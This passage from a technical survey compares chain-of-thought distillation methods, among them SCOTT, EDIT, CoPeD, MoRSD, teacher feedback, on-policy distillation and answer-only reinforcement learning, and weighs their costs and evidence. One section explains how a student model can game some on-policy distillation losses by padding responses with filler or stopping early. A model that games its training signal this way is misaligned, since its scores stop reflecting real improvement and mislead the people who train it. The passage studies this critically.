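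The second change is counterfactual training. The teacher also writes a rationale for a wrong answer, and the student learns to give that answer after reading it. The loss covers only the answer tokens, so the student doesn't learn to write the false rationale. A keyword marks these examples as counterfactual. Because the same question has different answers depending on the rationale, the student can't predict every answer from the question alone.

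To test whether students used their rationales, Wang and colleagues randomly replaced half the tokens in each rationale and had the student answer from the damaged text. A student trained on human-written rationales lost as little as 1.1 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so it had largely ignored the rationales. Contrastive decoding made students more sensitive to the damage, and counterfactual training made them more sensitive still. Tolerating noise isn't always a fault, but the student trained on human-written rationales also gained less from better rationales than the others did. All the students had similar accuracy, with the one trained on human-written rationales slightly ahead.

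The teacher needs two passes per token and writes two rationales per question, so it does about four times the usual computation. The method also requires access to the teacher's token probabilities. The trained student's answers follow from its rationales, but this does not help when a rationale is false.

### Paired traces and the 4.7%

In *Capture the Key in Reasoning to Enhance CoT Distillation Generalization*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) compare right and wrong rationales token by token. Their method, EDIT, starts with ChatGPT's rationales for 5,207 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks. For each of the 3,805 correct rationales, ChatGPT writes a similar but incorrect one. For each of the 1,402 incorrect rationales, it is given the correct answer and writes a corrected version.

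Software then finds the smallest set of edits that turns one member of a pair into the other. In the multiplication example, the pair might be:

> 40 × 6 = **240**. 7 × 6 = 42. **240** + 42 = **282**.
>
> 40 × 6 = **250**. 7 × 6 = 42. **250** + 42 = **292**.

The student first trains normally on all the correct rationales. In a second stage, the loss covers only the tokens in bold:

> loss = − α Σ log p(changed tokens, right trace) + β Σ log p(changed tokens, wrong trace)

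With α = 1 and β = 0.025, this mostly raises the probability of the right numbers and slightly lowers that of the wrong ones. (The paper's formula has the signs reversed, but its text makes the intention clear.) β has to be small because the probability of a wrong number can keep falling towards zero, which would otherwise let the second term dominate.

About 4.7% of the tokens in a rationale differed between the two versions, and Dai and colleagues describe these tokens as the key reasoning steps. But the researchers had asked ChatGPT to keep the versions similar, so the figure partly reflects the prompt. It also includes numbers that changed only because an earlier number changed, and it excludes essential steps that were correct in both versions. The figure is therefore not evidence that a student model doesn't need the other 95%.

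EDIT raised a LLaMA2-7B student's average score on five tests to 46.5%, from 41.8% after ordinary training. Adding the corrected rationales accounted for 2.5 points of the 4.7-point gain and the second stage for 2.2. The corrected rationales were written with the answer shown, which Lee and colleagues found harmful in mathematics, but this student was weak and most of the questions were multiple-choice, as was also the case where STaR gained from such rationales. A student trained in the ordinary way on all the same data, with the wrong rationales labelled, scored 43.8%.

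The results depend heavily on β, and doubling it to 0.05 lowered the average to 44.4%, about the same as skipping the second stage. Direct preference optimisation, a common method for training on pairs of good and bad responses, reduced the average to 8.1%, and the student repeated the question endlessly. Dai and colleagues attribute this failure to the many identical tokens in each pair, which their own loss excludes. EDIT requires a second rationale for every question and a second round of training. Each epoch of the second round takes about 90 minutes on four A100s, compared with 40 for the first.

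### CoPeD: revising and weighting

Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, use the same kind of pairs for a different exercise. Their method, CoPeD, trains the student on two tasks:

- Given a question, write the correct rationale, the words "the rationale is right" and the answer.
- Given a question, a wrong rationale and the words "the rationale is wrong", write the correct rationale.

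The student therefore never practises giving an answer after a rationale marked as wrong. CoPeD also gives each example in the first task a weight that depends on the student's loss on the rationale, *R*, and on the answer, *A*:

> weight ∝ exp[−(R + A + |R − A|) ÷ τ]

The weight depends only on the higher of the two losses, because the sum of two numbers plus the difference between them is always twice the larger one. Xie and colleagues, however, present the difference term as a check that the rationale and answer fit together. At their preferred setting, τ = 5, an example whose higher loss is 3 gets 45% of the weight of one whose higher loss is 1. This reduces the influence of rationales that lead away from the answer, and of any that are unfamiliar to the student. The weighting can't detect fluent nonsense, which the student in Chandra and colleagues' study predicted as easily as correct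 reasoning.

These are the accuracies on BIG-Bench Hard and the averages over the same five tests as before. CasCoD, the strongest competing method, trains the model on the rationale and the answer in two consecutive steps.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, BIG-Bench Hard | LLaMA2-7B, average | Mistral-7B, BIG-Bench Hard | Mistral-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5 | 44.3 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
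| SCOTT | 43.1 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 37.0 |
| CasCoD | 60.2 | 49.9 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| CoPeD | 69.8 | 52.9 | 75.2 | 61.2 |

CoPeD clearly beats ordinary training, but on Mistral it is no better than CasCoD on average. The researchers tried five settings of τ on the same test, and 69.8 was the best result. The other four settings gave 64.8 to 69.2.

SCOTT did far worse than ordinary training both here and in Dai and colleagues' experiments. Both groups used ChatGPT as the teacher, which may have prevented contrastive decoding, so they may have tested only the counterfactual half of the method. Even so, SCOTT's original results on four question-answering datasets evidently don't carry over to every kind of task.

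CoPeD's rationales also scored higher with two automatic judges. The share that supported the correct answer, which the paper calls soundness, rose from 59.3% to 70.2%. But accuracy on the same test rose by 11.3 points, and a student that gets more answers right will write more rationales that support them. The judges did not check each step. Xie and colleagues also tried having the student verify and correct its own rationales at inference time, and report that it struggles to tell whether they are right.

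The method needs a right and a wrong rationale for every question, so it roughly doubles the teacher's work and adds a second training task.

### MoRSD: choosing rationales that help this student

A project can also drop rationales instead of weighting them. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, propose MoRSD, which scores a rationale by how much it helps the student predict the known answer:

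> rationale difficulty = perplexity of the answer given question and rationale ÷ perplexity of the answer given question alone

Suppose the student assigns 282 a probability of 0.1 given only "What is 47 × 6?", and 0.8 given the rationale as well. If 282 is a single token, the perplexities are 10 and 1.25. The score is 0.125, and a low score means that the rationale helps.

The teacher writes many rationales per question. MoRSD removes rationales with wrong answers until the share of correct ones reaches a chosen level. It then discards near-duplicates until six remain for each question, and keeps the three with the lowest scores.

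Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 4.6% from fewer rationales, with a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model as the teacher and Flan-T5 models of 60 million to 3 billion parameters as the students. Much of the gain comes from one task, keeping track of objects that people swap. The 250-million-parameter student's score on that task rose from 67.1% to 99.6%, while its average gain on the other seven tests was 2.2 points. Its score on GSM8K rose from 4.4% to 7.0%, which is still too low to be useful.

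MoRSD keeps some rationales that lead to wrong answers if they help the student, but always pairs them with the correct answer. This scored about one point higher on average across four tests than using only correct rationales. Pairing the rationales with the teacher's answers instead lowered the average by about four points, so most of the benefit depends on having a reliable answer key.

A rationale can get a good score just for mentioning the answer. In the paper's main example, a barn held 28 bales of hay and now holds 54, and the question is how many Tim added. The rationale with the best score ends with the false statement that the barn now holds 26 bales. Because 26 is the right answer to the question, the statement still makes that answer easier to predict.

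MoRSD shortens training but doesn't reduce generation, because the teacher must generate all the rationales before the student can select among them. The student must also process every candidate, and its probabilities are informative only if it already has some ability.

### Teacher feedback on the student's own mistakes

All these methods use mistakes that the teacher made, often because it was asked to. *Democratizing Reasoning Ability* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, October 2023), an early alternative, used the student's mistakes instead. After a first round of ordinary training, the student, GPT-J, attempted every training question. For each question GPT-J got wrong, ChatGPT received the question, GPT-J's rationale and the right answer, and wrote better reasoning. GPT-J then trained on the corrections that ended on the right answer, and the cycle repeated.

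In one rationale, the student wrote that a haiku can't fit in a tweet because tweets are limited to 140 characters. ChatGPT replied with a haiku that fits, but when it didn't see the student's mistake, it agreed that a haiku was too long.

The student's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 15.6% after one round to 32.0% after four, and to 33.1% with an extra loss that taught it to represent right and wrong rationales differently. In the second round, the student reached 28.2% when ChatGPT saw its rationales and 26.5% when it didn't, so most of the gain came from further training on questions the student had failed. The third and fourth rounds added only 2.4 and 1.4 points, and on CommonsenseQA the third round slightly lowered the score.

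Each round requires new text from the teacher, and only a final-answer filter checks it. The student may also be making different mistakes by the time it finishes training on the corrections.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation shortens this cycle to a single training step. The student writes a response, the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it, and the student is updated using those probabilities. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent models trained this way.

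The loss is a reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities *S* are from the teacher's probabilities *T*. At each position in the student's text it is

> Σ S(token) × log [S(token) ÷ T(token)]

summed over all possible next tokens. Suppose the student has written "40 × 6 =" and gives 240 a probability of 0.7 and 250 a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01:

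> 0.7 × log(0.7 ÷ 0.99) + 0.3 × log(0.3 ÷ 0.01) = −0.24 + 1.02 = 0.78

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. Most projects estimate it from only the token the student wrote. Here the penalty is log(0.3 ÷ 0.01), or 3.4, if the student writes 250, and −0.35, a small reward, if it writes 240. The average over many attempts is the same 0.78.

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to imitate the teacher's text, including any mistakes in it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response itself and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, so it isn't trained to imitate the mistakes in its own text. The project can delete each response after the update instead of keeping a file of rationales. The student also practices continuing from its own text, which reduces exposure bias.

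"Reverse" means that the student's own probabilities weight the sum. A token that the student would practically never write therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report by the AI company Thinking Machines, says that supervised fine-tuning can introduce such tokens, and that on-policy training then improves the student's choices among tokens to which it already gives some probability. Projects therefore usually begin with ordinary distillation on stored traces, and any flaws in those traces still reach the student.

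The project needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens the teacher did not write, not only its text. In practice, this usually means running an open model. Requesting one probability per token keeps the amount of data manageable. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, comparing full distributions for a 6,000-token response would require 900 million numbers. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) uses only the sampled tokens to avoid storing and transferring that much data. As a compromise, *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes comparing only the student's few most probable tokens at each position.

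### What on-policy distillation costs

The most striking cost figures come from the developers of Qwen3, as Thinking Machines quotes them. Both of the later stages started from a similar student trained by ordinary distillation:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
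| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, reinforcement learning costs about $36,000 and on-policy distillation about $3,600. In distillation, the teacher model only has to process each response, which is much faster than generating it, and it scores every token.

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 60% on the AIME after ordinary distillation on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 more prompts raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that ordinary distillation would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and that on-policy distillation needs 9 to 30 times less compute. The lower figure assumes that the teacher's traces already exist.

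The 2-million-prompt comparison is an extrapolation from a trend line. The ratio leaves out the first 400,000 prompts. Counting them for both methods, along with the generation of the traces, reduces the advantage from 30 times to about 4 times. Those prompts came from the OpenThoughts project, whose final recipe doesn't filter answers, so the student model had already trained on a large set of unchecked traces.

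More recent reports suggest the hardware needs are modest. LMSYS (2026) describes running the method on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, using a training program called Miles. The student, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, learned to reason more briefly without losing performance. For a project that already has good traces, however, supervised fine-tuning is still far cheaper per run, as the multi-teacher comparisons in *Rethinking Self-Distillation* showed.

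### When the teacher's scores mislead

The teacher scores each token given the student's preceding text. If the student writes "40 × 6 = 250", the teacher penalises "250" but not a subsequent "250 + 42 = 292", which follows correctly from it. Thinking Machines gives a real example in which the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as a counting problem and ignored that ice melts. The teacher penalised the phrases that began this line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

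This is useful if the penalty on the first mistake is strong enough. However, *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the more of a wrong response a teacher had to continue from, the less often it reached the right answer. The paper proposes scoring only the early part of failed responses. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports a worse case, in which an already capable student trained only on problems it was failing. The student diverged less from the teacher as training went on, as intended, but its accuracy on new problems also fell.

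Repetition causes a similar problem. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) cut off student responses 200 tokens after repetition began and had a Qwen3-8B teacher continue them. The teacher continued the repetition in 93% of cases. It therefore gives repeated tokens a high probability, so the student gets no signal to stop. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise found that teachers scored needless checking favorably after the student had reached an answer.

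Some versions of the loss reward padding. If a 500-token response has a total score of −50, its average is −0.1 per token. Adding 4,500 filler tokens with scores near zero improves the average to −0.01, although the original 500 tokens are unchanged. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies this shortcut and the opposite one, stopping early while the score is good. A low reverse divergence always means that the teacher assigns the text high probability, which is why Thinking Machines had called it "unhackable", but a teacher can also assign high probability to bad text.

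A higher-scoring teacher doesn't guarantee a better student here either. Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher to distill into a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had already improved through reinforcement learning. The teacher scored slightly higher than the student but had not had that extra training. The student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning, as it did when its own earlier version was the teacher. In other experiments, teachers that had gained new skills through reinforcement learning helped much more than teachers from the same training pipeline as the student. The 1,800 GPU-hours for Qwen3 therefore depend on someone having already paid to train a suitable teacher.

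When a student and teacher reason too differently, Li and colleagues recommend starting with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's traces. This helps, but it requires stored rationales again.

### Reinforcement learning on answers alone

Reinforcement learning needs only questions with answers that software can check, not rationales or a teacher. The student writes several responses to each question, and the software rewards those that end with the correct answer. GRPO, a common version, scores each response by subtracting the average reward for that question from the response's own reward. If two of eight responses are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones score +0.75 and the others −0.25 before scaling. Training then uses that one score to make every token in the response more or less likely.

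Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers keeps a teacher's flawed rationales out of the training data, but the reward, like the final-answer filter, doesn't detect wrong steps. A response that contains a wrong step still gets the full reward for all its tokens if its final answer is correct. In Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiments, reinforcement learning raised accuracy but reduced the share of correct answers that had valid traces.

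Reinforcement learning also depends on the student succeeding sometimes. If all eight responses are wrong, they all score zero and the student learns nothing. A student that solves a problem 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. This is why weak students benefit from training on some rationales first. Misra and colleagues' model, for example, did much better when it first trained on rationales, even corrupted ones, than with reinforcement learning alone.

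On-policy distillation can identify which of the student's tokens was wrong and needs no answer key, but it pulls the student toward one teacher's habits. Reinforcement learning can make a student better than any available teacher. Projects can combine the two, since Miles can add the teacher's scores to a reinforcement-learning reward. A reward for the right answer would at least penalise a response that loops until it runs out of space.

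This table reports gains in accuracy or in how closely answers follow rationales, but not how many of the student's steps are valid.

| Method | Defect addressed | Extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOTT | Rationales that don't support the answer, and students that ignore them | About four times the teacher's work; needs token probabilities | Answers depend more on rationales at similar accuracy; much worse than ordinary training in two later comparisons |
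| EDIT | Errors at the steps where right and wrong traces differ | A second rationale per question and a second training stage | 4.7 points on average, about half from added rationales; sensitive to settings |
| CoPeD | Rationales that lead away from the answer | A wrong rationale per question and a second task | 8.6 points on LLaMA2 and 7.6 on Mistral, where a rival did as well |
| MoRSD | Rationales that don't help the particular student | Many rationales per question, all scored by the student | 4.6% on average, much of it from one task; about one point over correct rationales alone |
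| Teacher feedback | The student's own mistakes | New teacher text in every round | 15.6% to 32.0% on GSM8K, mostly from further training |
| On-policy distillation | Imitation of flawed traces; exposure bias | A teacher running throughout training; needs token probabilities | 55.0% to 74.4% on the AIME in 1,800 GPU-hours; can reinforce loops and early mistakes |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | Dependence on rationales | Many attempts per question; needs checkable answers | 55.0% to 67.6% on the AIME in 17,920 GPU-hours; rewards right answers with wrong steps |
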